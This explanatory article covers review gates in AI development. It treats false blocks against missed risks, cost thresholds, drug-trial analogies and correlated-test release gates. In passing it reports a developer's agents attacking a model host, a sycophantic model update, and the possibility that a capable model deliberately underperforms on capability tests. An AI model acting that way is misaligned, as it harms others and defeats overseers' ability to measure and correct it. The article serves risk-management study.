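# Review gates in AI development: balancing false blocks and missed risks

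## What a review gate does and the two ways it can fail

A review gate is a point in a development process where work must pass a stated check before it continues. Drug regulators run such gates, as do software teams that refuse to merge a change until the tests pass. In AI development, the candidate (whatever someone submits to the gate) may be a code change, a training run, a new model version or a public release. These gates began causing long delays in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, each held back a major training run for weeks while they worked on security and on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend).

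A review gate can fail in two ways. It can stop an acceptable candidate, which is a false block, or pass an unacceptable one, which is a missed risk. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical study of release gates for machine learning models, starts from the same two errors and points out that the common convention of requiring every test to pass guards only against missed risks.

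Gates are easy to confuse with guardrails, which are automatic rules that stop or flag an action while work is already under way. Guardrails make the same two mistakes as gates, blocking safe work and missing real risks, but they make them faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a guardrail from the weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI built a gentler guardrail for a long-running model that its staff had tried out. A monitor pauses the session, and the user can resume it after checking that nothing was wrong.

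### The parts of a gate

Every gate needs a trigger. For a code change, it is the request to merge. For a model, it may be a measurement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" threshold until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

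Reviewers judge a code change mostly on test results and their own reading of the change, but the evidence about a model is much messier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, outside research, consultation with experts, lessons from models already in use, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

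A decision rule turns the evidence into an outcome. The rule is often a threshold, meaning a score or count at which the decision changes. In Pollanen's model, the gate releases a candidate that passes at least r of its k tests. Pollanen excludes mandatory requirements from that count because doing well on other tests should not excuse a candidate from meeting them.

A rule's wording matters as much as its numerical threshold. A February article in Fortune (2026) covered a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without certain extra safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure a model's long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, replied that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked the autonomy that called for those safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group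 Encode thought OpenAI was blaming ambiguous criteria, and wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute, which is a good reason to define both the rule and how it will be measured before a model comes up for review.

Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Gates usually also allow overrides, in which an authorised person proceeds despite a block or stops despite a pass.

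A review gate can pass a candidate, block it, or hold it while people gather more evidence. Anthropic's delay of its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, was close to a hold, although the company also meant to use the time for repairs. The delay pushed the run back at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will get longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by then.

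Every review should leave a written record, whatever the outcome, because without one nobody could later work out which blocks were false. OpenAI, for example, prepares a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report on how the protections work and how the company verified them. Its advisory group reviews both before making a recommendation.

### Where AI developers place gates

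The most common gate reviews a code change before it is merged into the shared codebase. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems write code faster than people can thoroughly check it. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reported that an OpenAI model reviews all of the company's internal pull requests (proposed code changes).

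A second gate, used at Anthropic, comes before a training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The next point for a gate is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems start using a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies should at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, because a check at release can't stop a model from misbehaving in-house before then.

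Public release is the most familiar gate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model advances from each stage to the next, so release is the last of several gates.

### A thousand candidates

Suppose 1,000 candidates arrive at a gate and 20 of them are unacceptable. That share, 2%, is the base rate. The gate catches 90% of the unacceptable candidates and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, but a gate this accurate would be respectable.

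| | Gate blocks | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 18 (correct blocks) | 2 (missed risks) | 20 |
| Acceptable | 49 (false blocks) | 931 (correct passes) | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of unacceptable candidates that get through, 2 out of 20, or 10%. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable candidates that the gate stops, 49 out of 980, or 5%. A blocked team will want to know how likely the block is to be right, which neither rate measures. That likelihood is the gate's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. It is 18 out of 67, or 27%, so nearly three in four blocks are mistakes.

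Most of the gate's blocks are false, even though it blocks only 5% of acceptable candidates. There are 49 acceptable candidates for every unacceptable one, so blocking 5% of the acceptable ones produces more blocks than blocking 90% of the unacceptable ones. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is unacceptable are 1 to 49. The gate is 18 times as likely to block an unacceptable candidate as an acceptable one (90% divided by 5%), so the odds after a block are 18 to 49. This means that 18 in 67 blocks are justified, or about 27%, rather than the 95% that a 5% false block rate might suggest.

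For a base rate b, a miss rate m and a false-block rate f, the general formula is:

precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

With the same gate, precision rises to 82% at a base rate of 20% and falls to about 3.5% at a base rate of 0.2%. At the original 2%, the gate would have to cut its false-block rate from 5% to about 1.8%, without missing any more risks, for half its blocks to be correct.

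The gate is still useful. A block raises the chance that a candidate is unacceptable from 2% to 27%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.2% (2 in 933). A block is therefore a strong reason to look harder at a candidate, but it doesn't justify assuming that the team behind it did something wrong.

When most candidates are bad, the gate's passes become harder to trust than its blocks. Pollanen considers a training sweep that produces hundreds of checkpoints (saved versions of a model), few of them fit for release. With 100 flawed candidates for every good one, even a gate that rarely makes mistakes can release many flawed models. Pollanen calculates that for 99% of the released models to be acceptable, a good candidate must be roughly 10,000 times as likely to pass the gate as a flawed one. Pollanen also uses the word "precision", but to mean the share of passed models that are acceptable rather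 than the share of blocks that are correct. A developer who doesn't know the base rate can't tell whether to be more suspicious of the blocks or the passes.

### What each error costs

A false block delays work, and chips cost money even when no one is training on them. Companies rarely publish their false blocks, so the best guide to the effects is what they have reported about stopping work in general, whether or not the stop was needed. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on 20 September 2026, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

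Stopping work can also stop safety work. By August 2026 OpenAI had paused many workloads that involved Astra, its upcoming model, until it could move them into more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment workloads first, which implies that the pause had affected them too. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a third-party summary, says that OpenAI tuned its automated code reviewer for precision (the share of its comments that are correct) over recall (the share of real faults that it finds) to keep developers' trust. That means accepting some missed bugs so that engineers keep reading the comments. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of those comments. This figure only approximates precision, because an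 author may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one.

When a review gate misses a risk, the release can cause harm that the developer then has to undo. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was excessively agreeable, even validating users' negative emotions. OpenAI believed that the changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* reports that the company reverted the update and promised to treat such behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

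A missed risk often causes the delay that the gate was supposed to prevent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that entered limited internal use and then failed in ways the earlier evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Its response to the Hugging Face attack was much broader. The company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

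A rollback is not always possible. A company can end the risks from public or internal use of a model by withdrawing it. METR points out that training is much harder to reverse, because someone can steal a trained model even if the company never trains it further.

### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

A gate might compute a risk score for each candidate and block everything above a threshold. If the threshold is lowered, the gate blocks everything it blocked before, plus some more. Missed risks fall if the extra blocks include unacceptable candidates, and false blocks rise if they include acceptable ones. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Because the scores stay the same, changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once.

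The thousand candidates show how steep the tradeoff between missed risks and false blocks can be. Assume that the scores of acceptable and unacceptable candidates follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.93 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a gate can catch 90% of the unacceptable candidates while blocking 5% of the acceptable ones.

| Gate | Caught, of 20 | Missed | False blocks, of 980 | Precision |
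|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | 15 | 5 | 10 | 60% |
| Original threshold | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Stricter threshold | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| Average of two independent scores | 19 | 1 | 6 | 75% |

The stricter threshold catches one more bad candidate than the original but also stops 49 more good ones. To catch 99% of the bad candidates, the gate would have to stop about 269 good ones. Whether any of these tradeoffs is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Some real systems have a setting for this tradeoff. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that looks for bugs in code, has a search setting that controls how thorough it is, and more thorough searches also report more problems that don't exist.

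The bottom row of the table shows a different kind of change, the addition of a second score that is as good as the first and has independent errors. This pulls the two curves further apart, so the gate catches 19 of the 20 while false blocks drop from 49 to 6. Pollanen's tests show the same effect. Each test passes a flawed model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. A gate that requires 10 passes out of 10 keeps only 60% of the good models and clears about six flawed ones in a million. A gate that requires 17 passes out of 20 keeps 98% of the good models and clears about one flawed model in two million. The improvement is this large only because the tests err independently, and tests that share a blind spot add much less.

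Sometimes a gate needs a different kind of evidence. The GPT-4o update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a limited trial with users, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI, by its own account, had not tested it for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) before the rollout. A higher pass mark on the existing tests would probably have blocked other updates and let this one through. The most useful warning came from expert testers who thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave their remarks too little weight.

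Better evidence costs more to collect. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

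## How strict a gate should be

How strict a gate should be depends on three quantities: the cost of a false block (F), the cost of a missed risk (M) and the probability that the candidate is unacceptable (p). A block costs F if the candidate was acceptable, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)F. A pass costs M if the candidate was unacceptable, so the expected cost of passing is pM. Blocking is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

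block when p > F / (F + M)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), a study of automated classifiers, derives the same threshold and credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The formula applies when correct decisions have no cost. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) starts from a more general case, in which each of the four possible outcomes has its own cost. The formula still works if F is the extra cost of blocking an acceptable candidate rather than passing it, and M is the extra cost of passing an unacceptable candidate rather than blocking it.

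Suppose, for illustration, that a false block costs $20,000 in lost time and idle chips, and a missed risk costs $200,000. The gate should then block any candidate whose chance of being unacceptable is above 20,000 divided by 220,000, or 9.1%. It should stop a candidate with a 10% chance of being unacceptable, even though that candidate is probably fine. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) gives the example of refusing a large credit card payment, which can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate. If a missed risk costs $2 million instead, the threshold drops to 1%.

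A gate doesn't have to use the same blocking threshold for every change. A mistake in the code that controls who can read customer data does far more harm than a mistake on a help page, so changes to that code should have a lower threshold.

The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so any blocking threshold implies a ratio. Blocking at a probability of t implies that a missed risk costs (1 − t)/t times as much as a false block. A 50% threshold implies that the two errors cost the same, and a 5% threshold implies that a missed risk costs 19 times as much. Reviewers who cannot agree on a dollar figure may still be able to judge whether 19 is too high.

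### Starting from the base rate

Reviewers rarely start with p. They have a base rate, b, and a test result. As before, the result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely it is to come from an unacceptable candidate as from an acceptable one. In these terms, the rule becomes:

block when the likelihood ratio > (F/M) × (1 − b)/b

In the earlier example of a thousand candidates, the base rate was 2%, so (1 − b)/b is 49. If a false block costs $20,000 and a missed risk costs $200,000, evidence justifies a block when it is at least 4.9 times as likely for an unacceptable candidate as for an acceptable one. A failed check in that example was 18 times as likely, so blocking is justified even though nearly three in four blocks are mistakes. The 18 correct blocks avoid $3.6 million of harm, and the 49 false ones cost $980,000. At a base rate of 0.2%, the evidence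 would have to be about 50 times as likely, so the same failed check would not justify a block.

If a missed risk costs $2 million and the base rate is again 2%, the required ratio falls to 0.49. Evidence that points neither way has a ratio of 1, which is above that, so the gate should block by default and let a candidate through only when the evidence lowers its probability of being unacceptable from 2% to below 1%. A passed check in the example lowers it to about 0.2%.

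The costs also show which of the earlier thresholds was best. The totals below are for all thousand candidates.

| | False blocks | Missed risks | Total cost if M = $200,000 | Total cost if M = $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 20 | $4.0 million | $40.0 million |
| Looser threshold | 10 | 5 | $1.2 million | $10.2 million |
| Original threshold | 49 | 2 | $1.4 million | $5.0 million |
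| Stricter threshold | 98 | 1 | $2.2 million | $4.0 million |
| Average of two independent scores | 6 | 1 | $0.3 million | $2.1 million |

Of the three single-score thresholds, the loosest is cheapest when a missed risk costs $200,000, and the strictest is cheapest when it costs $2 million. Using the second score is cheaper than all three in both cases, not counting the cost of producing that score.

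*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost-based threshold needs calibrated estimates, meaning that about 9% of the candidates rated at 9% should turn out to be unacceptable. Without calibration, a score of 0.09 may only mean that the candidate looks worse than one scoring 0.08. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds that when a classifier is overconfident, a fixed cost threshold can't guarantee its error rates.

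A developer with enough past candidates can avoid the problem by trying many thresholds on them and keeping the one with the smallest total loss from wrong decisions. In the Wikipedia study, a threshold chosen this way led to a smaller loss than the theoretical one. But this only works if someone knows which past candidates were really unacceptable. That is hard to establish for code changes and may be impossible for catastrophes that have never happened.

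### What a hold is worth

If a gate can only pass or block, reviewers have to guess when there is little evidence. Holding the decision lets them gather more, and the harms of a false block and a missed risk limit how much that extra evidence is worth.

Without further review, the best decision has an expected cost of pM or (1 − p)F, whichever is smaller. A perfect review would remove that cost, so it is worth at most that much. At p = 5%, with the original costs, passing the candidate has an expected cost of $10,000 and blocking it has an expected cost of $19,000. The gate would therefore pass it, and a perfect review would be worth $10,000.

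A perfect review is worth the most at the 9.1% threshold, where the decision is closest. Its value there is about $18,200. At 2% it is worth $4,000, because the candidate will probably pass anyway and the pass will probably be right. The maximum value is always below F, the cost of a false block, so a hold that costs as much as a false block is never worth it under this rule. This matters for slow reviews, since the cost of a hold includes the delay to every acceptable candidate that waits.

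Reviewers make mistakes. If a review misses a share m of unacceptable candidates and wrongly rejects a share f of acceptable ones, following it leaves an expected loss of pmM + (1 − p)fF, and its value is lower than that of an error-free review by that amount. The table gives the value of three reviews of the 5% candidate, assuming that their errors are independent of whatever produced the 5% figure.

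| Review | Catches | Wrongly condemns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $10,000 |
| Good | 90% | 5% | $8,050 |
| Weak | 60% | 20% | $2,200 |
| Very weak | 50% | 30% | $0 |

The very weak review is worth nothing because no result from it would change the decision. A bad result raises the probability from 5% to about 8%, still below the 9.1% threshold, so the gate would pass the candidate either way. Anyone proposing a hold should be able to name a result that would change the decision, because without one there is no reason to delay the candidate.

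The option to hold a candidate also changes the thresholds for passing and blocking. Suppose each hold costs $5,000 and leads to the good review. The cheapest policy is to pass candidates with less than about a 3.3% chance of being unacceptable, hold those between 3.3% and 36%, and block the rest. A candidate that failed the original check has a 27% chance of being unacceptable, so it should get a second look, whereas a pass-or-block rule would have blocked it.

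### Drug approval as a test of the method

Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) face the same tradeoff and have far better data on its consequences. For them, a missed risk means approving an ineffective drug, and a false block means rejecting an effective one. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how strict clinical trials should be for different diseases. The conventional standard lets through 2.5% of ineffective drugs, whatever the disease.

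Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier working paper with the same title. They measure the harm of a wrong decision in health rather than money. The harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease. To calculate severity, they add the deaths the disease causes in a year to the years that patients live with disability, weighted by how bad the disability is, and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, where 1 would mean that everyone with the disease died. The harm of approving a drug that doesn't work is its side effects, which they put at 0.07 for every disease, using national data on harm from medical treatment.

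The method also counts the harm done during the trial. If the drug is useless, the participants who receive it suffer its side effects for nothing. If it works, every extra participant delays its arrival for everyone else. The method then finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest total expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% |
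| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.06% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.77% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% |

These figures come from the working paper. In the 2019 version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% threshold is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

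The basic rule makes a false-approval rate as high as 27.86% easier to accept. With F at 0.71 and M at 0.07, a regulator should reject a pancreatic cancer drug only when it is more than 91% likely to be useless. The threshold is that high because the patients have so little to lose. For prostate cancer, it is about 42%.

The weak point in Montazerhodjat and Lo's method is the base rate, which they set by assuming that half of the drugs reaching a trial work. If 60% work, the best false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Much of that increase occurs because the best trial size also shrinks. With the trial size held fixed, the rate rises only to about a third. Still, a ten-point change in the assumed base rate nearly doubles the recommended false-approval rate, and AI developers are also guessing at their base rates.

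Running the calculation backwards shows that a trial with the standard 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug would be the best design for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. None of the 25 diseases in the paper comes close to that description. According to the paper, the customary figures came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

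Drug approval has two advantages that AI gates lack. Approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one both harm patients, so the two errors can be measured in the same unit, and national statistics provide the data. People still disagree about how much weight each error should get. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that patients with a serious, fast-moving illness may accept more uncertainty to get a device sooner, while those with a milder illness and existing treatments may prefer to wait. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that a board of patient representatives estimate the harm from each error, while FDA officials alone make the decision.

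### When a missed risk could be catastrophic

The cost rule works best when errors are frequent and repairable, and their consequences fall on whoever runs the gate. Releasing a very capable model may meet none of these conditions.

If a false block would delay a release at a cost of $200 million, and a missed risk would do $1 trillion of harm, the threshold for blocking is a 0.02% probability of harm, or 1 in 5,000. If the harm would be $10 trillion, the threshold is 1 in 50,000. Nobody knows the harm to within a factor of ten, and it is hard to see what evaluation could distinguish those two probabilities. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the two inputs people know least about, the size of the harm and its probability.

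Irreversible harm is a different problem because losses may not average out. A company that reviews thousands of code changes a year will have losses close to the expected total, since its good and bad luck balance out, but a catastrophe may leave no later candidates to average over. A wrongly delayed release can also go ahead next month, whereas a stolen model can't be taken back.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend a margin of safety that grows with the scale and irreversibility of the harm. Some regulators are stricter about large harms than expected cost would suggest. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, but only 1 in 10 million for one with 100 deaths. The permitted probability therefore falls a hundredfold when the deaths increase tenfold, whereas the simple cost rule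 would lower the threshold only about tenfold.

Harm to outsiders is the hardest case, because the developer has a reason to leave it out of the calculation. In the earlier example, a missed risk costs $2 million. If the developer would pay only $200,000 of that and counts only its own losses, it will block a candidate only if its chance of being unacceptable is at least 9.1%. The right threshold, counting everyone's losses, is 1%. A candidate with a 5% chance of being unacceptable would therefore go through, even though the developer's arithmetic was correct.

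### Fixing the maximum risk first

The alternative is to decide how much risk is acceptable, then block as few good candidates as that limit allows. Conventional drug trials work this way. Their designers cap false approvals at 2.5%, then recruit enough patients to have a good chance of detecting a drug that works.

If a developer allowed at most one missed risk among the thousand candidates, it would have to use either the stricter threshold, which produces 98 false blocks, or the average of the two scores, which produces 6. To get fewer false blocks, it would need better evidence, because the limit would prevent it from relaxing the threshold.

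Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold, and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level, is instead a level of ability that triggers safeguards. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Under US aviation guidance, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

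When a risk falls between those two nuclear figures, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call this standard vague and say it encourages too much caution. But it shows that a developer can use a limit to rule out the worst risks and weigh costs to decide what to do about the rest.

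Costs and benefits also affect where the limit is set. Koessler and colleagues think that whoever sets a limit should always consider the benefits, even if those benefits can't be used to excuse a candidate that exceeds it. So the two approaches differ mainly in when they weigh costs and benefits. Weighing them in advance is a serious advantage, because a company with a finished model and a competitor about to release one has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

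Choosing a risk limit for a gate is hard, and copying one from another industry helps very little. The limits that different industries and countries set for an accident with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

The limit also needs to specify whether it covers each hazard, each release or a whole year. The US regulator for rocket launches replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast, with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. If an AI company allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per release and made 50 releases a year, it would accept about a 1 in 200 chance each year, so a limit on each release can look strict while the total risk keeps growing.

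For risks that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that a model causes. It is hard to decide what to compare the model with. If each company assumes that its competitors are about to release something just as dangerous, each can treat its own contribution as small and justify being reckless. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines and that many increasingly rely on this kind of comparison.

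### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set limits, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies when the harm falls on the public. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that food and drug companies aren't the sole judges of their own products' safety. It similarly calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set the limits, with margins of safety for uncertainty.

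The argument for a stricter gate is strong when outsiders bear the harm, because the developer leaves most of that harm out of its own calculations. It is much weaker for an ordinary code change whose failure would lose the company a day's work.

Outside limits are hard to apply, however, because a regulator needs expertise to check whether a company's risk estimate is sound and may have to produce its own. Another objection is that AI resembles electricity, a general-purpose technology with uses that its makers can't foresee and shouldn't have to answer for. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this objection and would concentrate on single events that cause large-scale harm, particularly where no other company further down the line could be held responsible.

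### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can reliably tell whether a model is under it. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues advise against basing any decision on risk estimates alone. Risk is hard to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from and people don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them.

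A strict limit would also reward a company for producing a low estimate. The company can partly address this by asking different experts about separate steps in a biological attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it, so that no single expert controls the final estimate of the chance of an attack.

Their compromise is to use risk limits to set capability thresholds. A company first states the risk it will accept. It then maps how a model could cause harm and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. At the gate, reviewers mostly test whether the model has reached that level. A high risk estimate can still trigger other steps, such as notifying the company's board or running more evaluations, which is a form of hold.

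Companies have adopted capability thresholds more readily than the risk limits behind them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers still express acceptable risk mostly through capability thresholds, although researchers have since proposed numerical risk tiers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It calls the framework's references to "acceptable" risk vague and recommends defining a maximum level of risk in terms of probability and severity. It also makes the fair point that the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down.

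In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer looked at five company frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They want companies to publish a number, even if it is a guess, so that others can criticise it. They also doubt that capability tests avoid the difficulty of estimating risk. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it, and a capable model might deliberately do badly.

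Koessler and colleagues consider capability evaluations much less uncertain than risk estimates. Measuring what a model did on a test is easier than predicting a catastrophe, but the measurement only helps if the test would have revealed the dangerous ability. A capability threshold therefore needs a safety margin below it. Google had one in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview set off an early warning for cyberattack ability although it had not reached the threshold itself.

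A gate can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2022) evaluates medical decisions based on estimated probabilities by their maximum regret, which is the furthest a decision could fall short of the best choice for the true probability. Suppose reviewers can say only that p lies between 0.1% and 5%, with F at $20,000 and M at $2 million. Passing the candidate could cost up to $81,000 more than blocking it, if p is 5%. Blocking it could cost up to about $18,000 more than passing it, if p is 0.1%. Blocking has the smaller maximum regret, so the gate should block the candidate by this criterion.

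With these two choices, the method amounts to comparing the middle of the range with F/(F + M). Here the middle is 2.55%, well above the threshold of 1%. If further testing showed that p couldn't exceed 1.5%, the middle would fall to 0.8% and the candidate could pass. When the threshold is very low, a wide range will usually lead to a block, even if the reviewers' best single guess is below the threshold. The team that wants to release the model therefore has to do the work of narrowing the range.

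## Combining test results into one decision

Release candidates usually face many tests, and the results rarely all agree. A pass-all gate releases a candidate only if it passes every test. An r-of-k gate releases a candidate if it passes at least r of k tests, so a 17-of-20 gate allows up to three failures.

Pollanen puts mandatory requirements, such as refusing to help someone make a nerve agent, in separate checks, all of which a model must pass. The r-of-k rule is for tests that imperfectly measure the same thing, such as ten benchmarks for whether a model's answers are reliable enough.

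When tests wrongly fail good models independently of one another, a gate that requires a model to pass every test becomes more likely to block a good model as tests are added. For example, if each test wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, that model has a 36% chance of passing all the tests in a suite of 20 and less than a 1% chance in a suite of 100.

### Pollanen's model, step by step

Pollanen's October 2026 model calculates how large r should be. Every candidate is either good or flawed. As before, each test passes 30% of flawed candidates and fails 5% of good ones.

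The tests can also err together. A flaw that gets past one benchmark will often get past similar ones. To represent this, the model gives every candidate a hidden number θ, drawn from a standard bell curve. A flawed candidate with a high θ has a flaw that the whole suite tends to overlook. A good candidate with a high θ has qualities that the whole suite tends to recognise. The candidate's score on each test is:

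score = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × noise

The noise is new for each test, while θ stays the same. A good candidate passes a test if its score is above −1.645, which happens 95% of the time, and a flawed one passes if its score is above 0.524, which happens 30% of the time. The tests err independently when the correlation ρ is 0 and nearly all give the same result when ρ is near 1.

Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the gate requires 20 passes out of 20. A flawed candidate with an average θ passes each test about 27% of the time and almost never passes all 20. A flawed candidate with a θ two standard deviations above average passes each test about 75% of the time and passes all 20 about once in 300 attempts. Across all flawed candidates, the chance of getting through the gate is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of these false releases come from the few candidates that happen to suit the tests and so have a high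 θ. If the tests were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 29 billion.

Averaging over θ gives two probabilities for any gate: the chance q that a flawed candidate gets through, and the chance s that a good one does. If there are R flawed candidates for every good one, the share of released models that are good is:

release precision = 1 / (1 + R × q/s)

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 flawed candidates and 10 good ones, so the ratio of flawed to good (R) is 100. The target is 99% release precision, meaning that 99% of released candidates are good. Each test passes 95% of good candidates and 30% of flawed ones. If candidates must pass all eight independent tests, a good one has a 0.95^8, or 66%, chance of release (s), and a flawed one has a 0.3^8, or about 0.0066%, chance (q). Release precision is then just over 99%. With seven tests, it would be only 97%.

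Pollanen proves that raising r always raises release precision, as long as the correlation is the same for good and flawed candidates. A team that looks only at release precision will therefore choose pass-all, even if that blocks many good models. Pollanen instead recommends the smallest r that meets the target, because a more lenient gate keeps more good models. With 20 independent tests, that is a 15-of-20 gate, which keeps nearly every good model. A pass-all gate also meets the 99% target but keeps 36% of good models.

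Sometimes no value of r meets the target, and even requiring every test to pass isn't enough. The team then has to find better tests or accept a lower target.

### What correlation costs

The next table shows what two gates would release, on average, from the pool of 10 good and 1,000 flawed candidates.

| Gate | Correlation | Good models released | Flawed models released | Release precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
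| 15 of 20 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.04 | 99.6% |
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 3.6 | Almost none | Over 99.9% |
| 15 of 20 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 45 | 17.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 85.6% |

The gate that requires 15 of 20 tests to pass works very well when the tests' errors are independent, but very poorly when those errors have a correlation of 0.3, even though each test is as accurate as before. Requiring all 20 to pass helps a lot, but not enough to meet the target.

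A team can keep a pass-all gate and add tests until it reaches 99%. Pollanen calculates how many it would need.

| Correlation | Tests needed | Good models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | Under 10% |

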